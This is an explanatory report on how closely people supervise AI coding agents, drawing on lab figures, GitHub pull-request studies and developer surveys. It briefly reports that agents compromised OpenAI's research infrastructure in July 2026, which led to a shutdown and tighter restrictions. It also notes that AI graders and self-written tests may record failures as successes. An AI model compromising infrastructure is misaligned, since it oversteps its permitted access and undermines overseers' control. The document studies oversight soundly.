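In the transcripts, the longest run of tool calls without human input rose from an average of 9.8 in February to 21.2 in August. Messages from people fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per transcript, even though the tasks became somewhat harder. Interventions per session among Anthropic's staff also fell later. People steered Claude less often but still said that most of their work needed them. Both can be true if they moved their effort from guiding Claude to checking its results, though the transcripts don't show whether they did the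 checking.

In the interviews, staff said they handed over work that was easy to verify, low-stakes or boring. They kept high-level design and any decision that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organization. The rule for a half-shipped order would fall in the second group, since it depends on how the shop wants to treat its customers. But this division was changing, as the share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to about 10% in six months. The models used then, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, are now well out of date.

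Some staff doubted they would remain able to check the work they delegated. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognized as a problem. Anthropic calls this worry the "paradox of supervision", and Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators losing their skills. A few engineers sometimes do a task by hand to stay in practice, even when they know Claude could do it.

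Colleagues may also see less of each other's work. One Anthropic employee said that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This saves time, and OpenAI presents it as removing a bottleneck, but it also gives colleagues fewer chances to notice that an experiment itself is a bad idea.

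People at OpenAI kept the power to stop work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In August it restricted work on Astra further. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The company could therefore halt work on one model without much reducing the total training that people had to supervise.

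### "AI wrote it" and "no human steered it"

Google's published figures seem to contradict each other. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates three quarters of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025, and that human developers review it. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

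There is no contradiction, because the first figure is about who produced the text of the code and the second is about whether a person influenced the change. Either can be high or low whatever the other is, as four imaginary teams at the web shop show:

| How the team works | Share of code that AI wrote | Share of changes that nobody steered |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers type the code and accept an occasional suggestion | Low | Low |
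| Agents write every feature, and the owner sets the rules and corrects the results | High | Low |
| Programmers write the large features, and an agent makes dozens of one-line updates unattended | Low | High |
| Agents pick up customer complaints, write fixes and merge them | High | High |

Google in 2026 looks most like the second team, where the owner can decide exactly what happens to the lamp without ever writing a line of code. OpenAI has built products with no hand-written code, but that alone doesn't show whether it works like the second team or the fourth.

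The third team's figures are possible because one measures lines of code and the other counts changes. If an agent makes 60 one-line updates in a week and programmers make 40 changes of 500 lines each, AI has written 0.3% of the code, but nobody steered 60% of the changes. Google's 75% is a share of code and its 88% is a share of changes, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

The 88% also depends on what counts as steering. If a person's first request counts, the other 12% consists only of changes that agents started on their own. If it doesn't, the 12% may include changes that a person requested and then left alone, which is much less striking. "Contribute" is just as broad, since it could mean answering one question or writing half the code. A person may also have reviewed some of the changes that nobody steered.

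One of Google's own projects shows how far the measures can diverge. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe leaving a model to look for ways to speed up an open-source Google framework. It ran unattended for 11 hours on a codebase with nearly 17,000 tests. People wrote the instructions beforehand and reviewed the results afterwards, accepting two of the model's optimizations and rejecting four. Google published this example to promote a new model, so it probably isn't typical.

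Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. This measure falls between authorship and steering. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A high score on this index would mean that people had stopped specifying most of the steps, but they could still be in control, as in this example, where a person authorized the result.

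### How the laboratories judge success

OpenAI checked whether tasks had succeeded using what it calls an "agentic classifier", apparently an AI agent that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. Some such method is unavoidable because no team of people could read that many sessions. Anthropic's index also relies partly on ratings by Claude. An AI grader may misread a vague request in the same way as the agent did, and so record a failure as a success. The same problem can arise when an agent writes tests for its own code.

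OpenAI's September figures cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 remained uncertain, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks probably include many that nobody checked, and those matter most for judging supervision.

Some faults appear only later. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A grader who had scored the collection on the first day might have passed every manuscript. Mathematicians were eager to look for mistakes in these results, but a script that processes one team's experimental data may have no readers.

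The mix of tasks can also change the success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If a team gives them one monitoring task for every nine serving-code tasks, the overall rate is about 30%. If the team switches to equal numbers, the rate rises to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% may come from researchers having learned what to delegate.

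The published figures could also understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work, and the figures would be too low if the tasks within each time band also became harder. Unaided completion rose by more than 20 percentage points in both bands, so better agents probably account for a good part of the increase. OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of changing tasks by giving old and new agents the same set of tasks, though that set would gradually stop resembling what researchers do.

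### Companies reporting on their own products

*The work now within reach*, an OpenAI article about its business, cites the 3.1 agent-workdays while arguing that better models make more work worth paying for. OpenAI charges for usage, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing this measure. Answers to Anthropic's survey weren't anonymous, and the company warns that employees may have exaggerated how much Claude helps them.

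But laboratories also publish results that are unlikely to help sales. OpenAI published the 25% success rate and its researchers' complaints. Google's safety report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. That is a modest claim for a company launching a model, but it also suited Google in a document about risk, because the opposite finding would have raised questions about safeguards.

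Six weeks later, in an interview about the laboratory's progress, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His claim could be true even if people steered almost every code change, so it doesn't undermine the 88%. It is harder to reconcile with the finding on acceleration, unless AI sped up some parts of the work while others, such as the supply of computing power, limited overall progress.

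Outside assessment would help, but there has been only a little. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate covered speed and had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. To assess supervision, it would be more useful for outside programmers to grade a random sample of delegated tasks a month or two after the agents finished, when errors such as a wrong refund would have had time to show up in the accounts.

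## Public code repositories: who reviews and merges what agents submit

Outsiders can't check most of the laboratories' figures, but anyone can read a public repository on GitHub, including the dated record of who proposed, commented on and merged each change. Researchers have used these records to study hundreds of thousands of pull requests from coding agents.

### One change from task to merge

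*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which Claude Code opened a pull request and wrote its description, and developers then added several commits to improve the code. The table shows the same process for the web shop's cancel button, with a colleague's review added.

| Step | What a person could check | What the repository records |
|---|---|---|
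| The owner asks for a cancel button | Whether the request covers half-shipped orders | The request, if the owner posted it on GitHub |
| The agent plans and edits | The plan, the agent's questions, each action | Usually nothing |
| The agent opens a pull request | The diff | The account, time, description and commits |
| Tests and a review bot run | Whether any test cancels a half-shipped order | Test results and the bot's comments |
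| A colleague reviews | The refund rule | Comments, or an approval with its time |
| Somebody revises the code | Whether the revision fixes the rule | New commits and the accounts they came from |
| Somebody merges | The whole change, one last time | The account and time |
| Customers use the button | The shop's accounts | A later repair, or a revert (a change that undoes the first one) |

A person could catch the wrong refund at any of these steps, but reading code leaves no trace. If an owner reads the whole diff, finds nothing wrong and merges it, the repository's record is the same as if she had merged it without looking. A colleague's approval is only slightly more informative, because it takes one click whether the colleague spent an hour on the code or ten seconds.

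### Recognizing an agent's work

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced AIDev, the best-known collection of agents' pull requests, in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. They found the pull requests by searching GitHub for marks that agents leave. Devin has its own account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor start their branch names with their own names, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

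This method misses agent work without a mark, such as changes from which a developer has deleted the line, and some of that work ends up in the "human" group. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests from AIDev's human sample because AI tools or other bots had created them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) acknowledges that its "human" group is strictly the group without detected agent marks. If people treat agents' work differently, hidden agent work in the human group will make that difference look smaller than it is.

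The first version of the AIDev dataset contained 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories, up to 22 June 2025. A later version, described in *AIDev* (2026), contains 932,791, up to 1 August 2025. About 90% of the pull requests in the first version came from Codex and only 0.3% from Claude Code. By the end of October 2026, about 21% of the public pull requests sampled by Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a tracker still in preview, carried an agent's mark, nearly always Claude's. Much of the published research therefore describes an outdated mix of agents.

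### How often people accept agents' changes

Li and colleagues compared pull requests from agents and people, including only popular projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). This left 7,122 pull requests from agents and about 6,600 from people.

| Who made the change | Merged | Closed without merging | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 hours |
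| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 hours |

The first two percentages in each row don't add up to 100, presumably because some pull requests were still open. Copilot had the largest undecided share, at about 30%. Among decided pull requests, the merge rate was 83% for people, 75% for Codex and 54% for Copilot. The agents still did worse than people, but by less than in the table.

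Li and colleagues worry that Codex's 18-minute median means superficial review. That is possible, but small changes don't take long to read. The typical Claude Code change in Watanabe's study added 48 lines, which would take about ten minutes to review at the 300 lines an hour recommended in the Cisco study. A developer may also have reviewed the code in Codex before opening the pull request, and the 18 minutes would not include that time.

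A high merge rate doesn't show that anyone besides the developer approved the code. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers who lost access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and later regained it. Their merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had the model (95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher). Around 70% of their pull requests were in their own repositories, where they could presumably keep correcting the agent until they were satisfied and then merge the result themselves. The merge rate in such repositories is therefore weak evidence of how good the model is, and even weaker evidence of independent review.

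### How often a person reviews them

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars in the later version of AIDev. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. Of those that did, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI tools, 10.1% only by people, and 31.1% by both, so about 16% of all the pull requests had a recorded review by a person.

That sounds alarming, but many projects rarely record reviews of anything. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared agents' and people's changes in the same repositories:

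| Recorded review | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| At least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The last row, the most important for human control, shows that people in these projects reviewed agents' changes almost exactly as often as they reviewed each other's.

People's comments on agents' changes differed in content, though. About 26% were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's changes. Duma and colleagues classed about 0.43 comments per agent change and 0.74 per human change as human review. Even this category includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), so the counts don't measure how carefully anyone read the code. An instruction to an agent may also follow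 a close reading, as when someone who has understood the problem tells the agent to refund only the unshipped items.

Other evidence suggests that people put more effort into reviewing AI-written code. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code came from AI, as summarized in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* The extra rounds could mean that people examined the code more closely or that it needed more correcting.

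Reviews by AI tools are often automatic. Microsoft has enabled Copilot's reviewer for every pull request to its .NET project, whoever wrote it, so a bot's review there doesn't mean anyone thought the change needed checking. The reviewer and the author may also come from the same company, which makes shared mistakes more likely. In Li's data, Copilot's own review bot supplied 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's changes. More bot comments don't seem to help much. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima and Bangash, 2026) found that pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve and that the comments were of lower average quality, although difficult changes may attract more comments.

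### Is human review becoming more or less common?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the full pull request histories of a set of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for people's changes. The researchers think developers were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked and later began to treat it like people's work. A shift towards more careful projects, or towards different agents, could explain some of the fall.

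They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. Both findings could be right. If careful teams adopt agents later than careless ones, the overall review rate can rise even while each reviewer pays less attention.

The 14% baseline for people's own changes is far lower than the figure for Duma's shared repositories, where about 69% of people's changes had no human review. Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged changes and used different projects, but the gap is so large that the studies probably also differ in what they count as a review. Comparing their percentages is therefore risky.

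According to Agarwal and colleagues, 40.1% of agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had launched the agent, while the comparable figure for people's changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

GitHub's records can't show whether a second person reviewed an agent's change, because the accounts they list depend on the tool. Devin works from its own account, so if a shop owner asks it for a cancel button and approves the result, two accounts appear. Claude Code usually works under the owner's account, so the same events look like an owner merging her own code. In both cases, only one person has seen the change. For a change such as a refund rule, it seems better to count the owner as the author, since a second person might think of a case she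 forgot, such as a half-shipped order. But her approval is still a human check, and a study that ignores it will overstate how much agents do alone.

### Who revises the code before the merge

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on 364 merged agent pull requests that researchers inspected by hand. In 79.1% of them, they found no feedback to the agent and no commits from a reviewer. In 7.7%, a person's feedback led to changes, and in another 7.7% a reviewer edited the code directly. The remaining 5.5% were unclear.

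People were visibly involved in 59% of Copilot's changes, 23% of Devin's and under 1% of Codex's (one out of 167). Much of this difference may come from where people make corrections, since Codex's users are unlikely to have cared so much less about their code. Copilot opens its pull request before it finishes the work, so people correct it in public, while Codex's users can ask for corrections before a pull request exists.

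This also makes averages across agents unreliable. Codex supplied 65% of the 33,596 changes that Duma and colleagues studied, according to the breakdown in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), for example, changes with a line crediting a co-author had a merge rate 21.8 percentage points lower than changes without one, but 23.7 points higher when Codex was left out.

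Watanabe and colleagues made a better comparison by matching 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects without an agent. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The agent's rate is far above the 52.5% for Claude Code in AIDev, probably in part because the matching left only developers who had contributed to the project before and excluded open pull requests.

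Among merged changes, 45.1% of the agent's and 41.5% of the developers' own had more than one commit. Watanabe and colleagues treat the later commits as revisions, and found no significant difference in size between the two groups' revisions. Of the revised agent changes, 47.7% needed a bug fix, 29.0% a documentation update and 27.1% some restructuring. The paper attributes these revisions to people, but commit counts can't show whether a developer typed the fix or told Claude to make it. Who made the fix hardly matters for control over the result, as long as a person noticed the bug.

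The study covered agent changes of every kind. In a sample of the merged changes, 31% fixed bugs, and the researchers didn't sort these by severity. Later work sometimes overstates how specific this evidence is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), for example, cites it as showing the benefits of human revisions to agent changes that handle critical bugs.

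### Repairs after the merge

If reviewers miss more faults in agents' code, teams should have to fix that code more often. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed problems a merged change had introduced. They used a model to judge each candidate. A person rechecked a sample of the fixes the model had identified and found that 90% were correct.

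Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). So agents' changes probably needed repair more often, but the vast majority needed none that anyone noticed in the first month.

When an agent's change needed fixing, the same agent opened 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed it, and people opened 27.4%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents largely finish their own job. That fairly describes who wrote the fixes, but the figures don't show who discovered the faults. For example, a customer may have complained to a shop's owner, who then asked the agent for a fix, and the record would show only the agent's second pull request.

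Other studies have reached different results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced known bugs to the changes that caused them and found that agents' changes were responsible slightly less often than people's, though the difference was significant in only one of the periods it compared. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) applied several earlier studies' methods to one dataset. Agents' code needed repairs at 0.68 times the rate of human code when the researchers identified repairs by keywords, and at 1.37 times the rate when a language model identified them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

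The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that agents' merged code is better or worse. All of these methods miss faults that nobody reports, such as a rule that refunds customers too much.

### Sarkar's study of companies that adopted Cursor's agent

Strangers can submit changes to public projects, many of which have a single maintainer, and there may be nobody paid to review those changes. Companies can require approvals for changes to their code, although some teams have deliberately dropped human review.

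Cursor released a coding agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, used this change as a natural experiment, comparing 24 organizations that already had Cursor with eight that didn't. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, weekly merges rose 39% after the agent became the default, with no significant change in reverts over the next six months.

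The 39% comes from comparing how the two groups changed. For example, if merges rose from 100 to 150 a week in organizations with Cursor and from 100 to 108 in the others, the effect would be 39%, because 150 is 39% more than 108. The calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is hard to confirm with only eight organizations for comparison. Dhanorkar and colleagues give Sarkar's result as 26%. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports both 39% and a rise of "more than a quarter", so there seem to be two estimates, and the smaller may be safer to quote.

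Sarkar's result is good evidence that companies merged more code, but it doesn't show how closely anyone checked it. If reviewers spent the same total time as before, 39% more merges would leave them 28% less time for each. Reverts stayed stable, which is mildly reassuring, but a team that found the wrong refund rule would probably correct it in a new change and keep the cancel button, which wouldn't count as a revert.

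Like GitClear's figures, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* suggests that the amount of finished software grows much less than the amount of code. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimates that autonomous agents raised commits by 180% but projects by only 50%. Human review may be one of the things slowing the later stages, though these two figures alone can't show that.

Company records can also leave it unclear whether a person or an agent acted. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study at a financial technology start-up, had to search agent session transcripts to find out whether agents had issued approvals themselves.

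## Watching, interviewing and surveying developers

A public repository shows that someone merged a change, but not whether they read it first. To find out, researchers have to watch programmers at work or ask them about it. Watching takes a long time, so those studies cover only one or two dozen people. Surveys reach thousands, but people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

### Copilot users in 2022

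In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Barke, James and Polikarpova describe how 20 programmers used an early version of GitHub Copilot. Fifteen came from universities, and nine had used Copilot before. The researchers asked each of them to work on an assigned programming task for 20 to 40 minutes and talk through what they were doing.

The programmers switched between two ways of working. When they already knew what to write, they used Copilot to type it faster. They scanned each suggestion for the function names or loop they expected and accepted or rejected it within seconds. One participant dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. When they weren't sure how to proceed, they used Copilot to explore. They wrote a comment describing what they wanted, compared several suggestions, and checked the code by reading it closely, running it or looking up the documentation. In total, the participants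 spent 249 minutes exploring and 105 minutes using Copilot to type faster.

Programmers who had an answer in mind could often check a suggestion against it with a quick glance. Those who were exploring had less to compare a suggestion with. One felt confident about unfamiliar networking code because several of Copilot's suggestions called the same function. Another never finished the task because Copilot's code opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant spent a long time adding code unrelated to the fault.

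Copilot sometimes helped with specification too. One participant was writing a chat program when Copilot suggested a check that two users were distinct. The participant said they probably wouldn't have remembered this at first. A suggestion could remind the web shop's programmer about half-shipped orders in the same way.

The tasks were small and most of the participants weren't working programmers, so the study is weak evidence about professional practice in 2022. But it shows how closely people could follow the tool. Many found that suggestions longer than the line or two they had in mind interrupted their work, and three had switched Copilot off before the study because it distracted them.

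### Thirteen developers at work with agents

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them. These developers chose their own tasks, and most used Cursor or Claude Code. The researchers also surveyed 99 other developers.

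The developers gave the agent very little work at a time. The researchers counted how many steps the agent carried out per prompt, where a step is a single instruction such as an item on a to-do list. The median developer averaged 1.8 steps, and the averages ranged from 1 to 5. Two developers had plans of 70 steps or more, but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. For the cancel button, a developer might ask the agent to give each item in an order its own status, look at the result, and only then ask for the refund.

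The developers also kept control of the planning. Two of the 13 were only fixing bugs. Of the other 11, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change, and all nine knew the area they were working in well. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the coding. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked. So the developers who knew the least about the code also read the least of it. That is understandable, since reading code is less useful to someone who can't judge it, but it means developers' checks are weakest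 when they are also least likely to spot a problem by other means.

### The work developers keep

The survey asked open questions about which tasks suit agents. Huang and colleagues sorted the answers and counted how many people called each kind of work suitable or unsuitable:

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or straightforward tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
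| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level plans, such as the design of a system | 13 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic, or work that needs knowledge of the field | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

These numbers include only people who brought a topic up. Eight of the 99 people said they kept high-stakes work away from agents, but the other 91 may well do the same without having mentioned it.

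These developers would mostly keep business logic, such as the rule for a half-shipped order, for themselves and hand over small, straightforward tasks. "Add a cancel button" sounds like one of those tasks, but it includes deciding that rule. An owner who sorts work this way could therefore hand over a decision she meant to keep.

### Do professionals avoid vibe coding?

Huang and colleagues conclude that professional developers "do not vibe code" and instead control agents through planning and supervision. The observations support this fairly well for experienced developers working on code they know, but not for professionals in general.

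Three of the 13 didn't necessarily read the code, although they supervised the agent in other ways. One survey respondent said that a prototype of around 2,000 lines "can even be vibe coded efficiently". The survey had no question about how much of the code people read, but on average, respondents felt they had to change the agent's code about half the time. Someone who changes code has presumably looked at some of it, but may not have looked at the rest.

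The setting probably also made participants more careful, since most people would read a diff more closely with two researchers on the call asking about their workflow.

### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft, on separate teams. All 17 used agents for their jobs at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The paper came out in June 2026, six months after Huang's, but it doesn't describe a later stage of the technology than Huang's because the interviews took place in July and August 2025.

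The researchers sorted what people told them into four forms of oversight, according to when each takes place.

The first is control set before the agent has a task. One engineering manager keeps a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another developer constantly improves a file of standing instructions in the repository, which he considers his most important asset. A third uses the default settings and has never looked into the alternatives. Rules like these can be effective, but people write them only for failures they have seen or can imagine. The shop's owner, for example, would write a rule about half-shipped orders only if she had thought of them.

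Next, developers draft a plan with the agent, question it and split the work into pieces they can test separately. One sometimes writes the central piece of code himself and gives it to the agent as a starting point. Another had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent alone, because it would make a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. It is hard to know how much to spell out. For example, a third developer said that an agent asked for a journey from X to Y with a break at T may build exactly that, whereas a good programmer would realize that people will want to choose how long they stop.

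Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in if necessary. The interviewees rarely did this, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning. Some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an agent taking unusually long. One found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't get it back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

These experienced users mostly checked the agent's work afterwards, which is some evidence against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users stop approving individual actions because they monitor the agent instead. But the tasks they delegated at work typically took the agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so there was little to monitor. People who leave an agent running for an hour may behave differently.

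Developers talked about reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of control. One skims the diff, then reviews the most important changes first. Another reads and approves every line, because colleagues may ask him in a meeting exactly how the code works. If a reviewer asks the agent to fix a fault, the review has to start again, since the agent may have changed something else too.

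How carefully developers reviewed the agent's work depended on what the software was for. One developer with more than ten years of programming experience, who often builds prototypes, was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo, which is close to vibe coding. Whether professionals vibe code may therefore depend more on the project than on the person.

### Shortcuts in review

The interviewees couldn't check everything, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts they used.

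Some interviewees treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it went on to do. One said he looks at the plan, objects if he doesn't like something, and doesn't care what the agent does in between. This saves a lot of reading, and a plan is a good place to notice a mistake such as a wrong refund rule. But relying on the plan only works if the agent follows it, and the same group complained that agents sometimes go off on a tangent.

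Others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer had the agent run the tests and show him the results, because they were easier to review than the code. Another thought people could stop reading the code altogether, on the demanding condition that a person takes full responsibility for the tests and the specification captures everything the product's designers want. In Huang's survey, writing tests was one of the jobs developers were happiest to give to agents. A developer who does this and also treats a pass as a guarantee is relying on tests the agent wrote.

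Some developers also skim the agent's changes. One looks at the first line of each function, which gives its name and inputs, and asks the agent about any function that seems unnecessary. Another has the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through a large change. These checks can catch a missing or unnecessary part, but they would probably miss the wrong refund, because a function that refunds too much can have the same name and inputs as one that refunds the right amount.

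Finally, people trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said he "reviewed every line and they looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, much as Barke's participant had trusted code that appeared in several suggestions. Agreement is some evidence that the code is correct, but models can make the same mistake, and if the prompt leaves out half-shipped orders, both agents have to guess how to handle them.

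Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary ways to cope with an impossible amount of checking, not as laziness. That seems fair, but the interviews can't show which shortcuts are safe, because nobody counted the faults the shortcuts missed. The developer who learned Go also shows how surveys can mislead, since he could honestly answer yes if asked whether he reviews all AI-written code.

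### LeadDev's survey on code review

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom answered every question. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. The company benefits if people believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed, though that doesn't make the answers wrong.

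The headline figure is that 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. In addition, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before the merge. Those figures add up to 129%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 29% reported both agent and manual review. It is unclear from the wording whether "those agents" means the same session that wrote the code or a fresh one from the same product, which would at least start without the first session's reasoning.

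The answers about understanding are more worrying. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Kerner doesn't give the remaining answers to that question, so the other 74% may include many people who were fairly confident. But 58% said they understood the intent of the changes and not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that the code runs and passes its tests. By the same arithmetic, at least 40% of respondents said both that developers review most or all of the code by hand and that they themselves don't understand every detail, so "manual review" evidently covers a wide range of effort.

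Understanding the intent isn't much help with the cancel button. Everybody understands that it should cancel orders. The mistake is in a detail.

Teams could still manage if reviewers knew which changes to read closely, but 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know this. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects might spread. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip review until their record improves. With these records, the company can tell if it is sorting changes badly. Few others could do the same immediately, since only 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that reach production.

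LeadDev also asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The most common answer, at 48%, was the person who requested the change, while 14% chose the person who approved it. If accountability works that way in practice, the shop's owner would be accountable for a refund rule that she never specified and that no person had read.

### What surveys mean by trust

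Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest surveys in the field. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 answered a question about how far people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
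| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reports that more than 87% have some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The comparison is doubtful because a developer could go from counting as distrustful to counting as trusting without changing her mind. In 2025, 46% of developers said they didn't trust the accuracy of AI output, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). A developer who checks AI's code because she doubts its accuracy would probably have been among them. In 2026 she could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and be counted as trusting.

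In the 2026 survey, fewer than 7% of respondents trust AI with important decisions, which fits what the developers in Huang's study said a year earlier. The most common answer was that they trust AI when its work is easy to verify, but this doesn't show whether they verify it, or what they do when verification is hard.

People also seem to keep AI away from live systems. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% used AI to write code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot software in production. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that developers still use manual checks to decide what reaches production. Stack Overflow sells companies its collection of human-checked answers as a way to make AI more trustworthy, so it also has some commercial interest in the subject.

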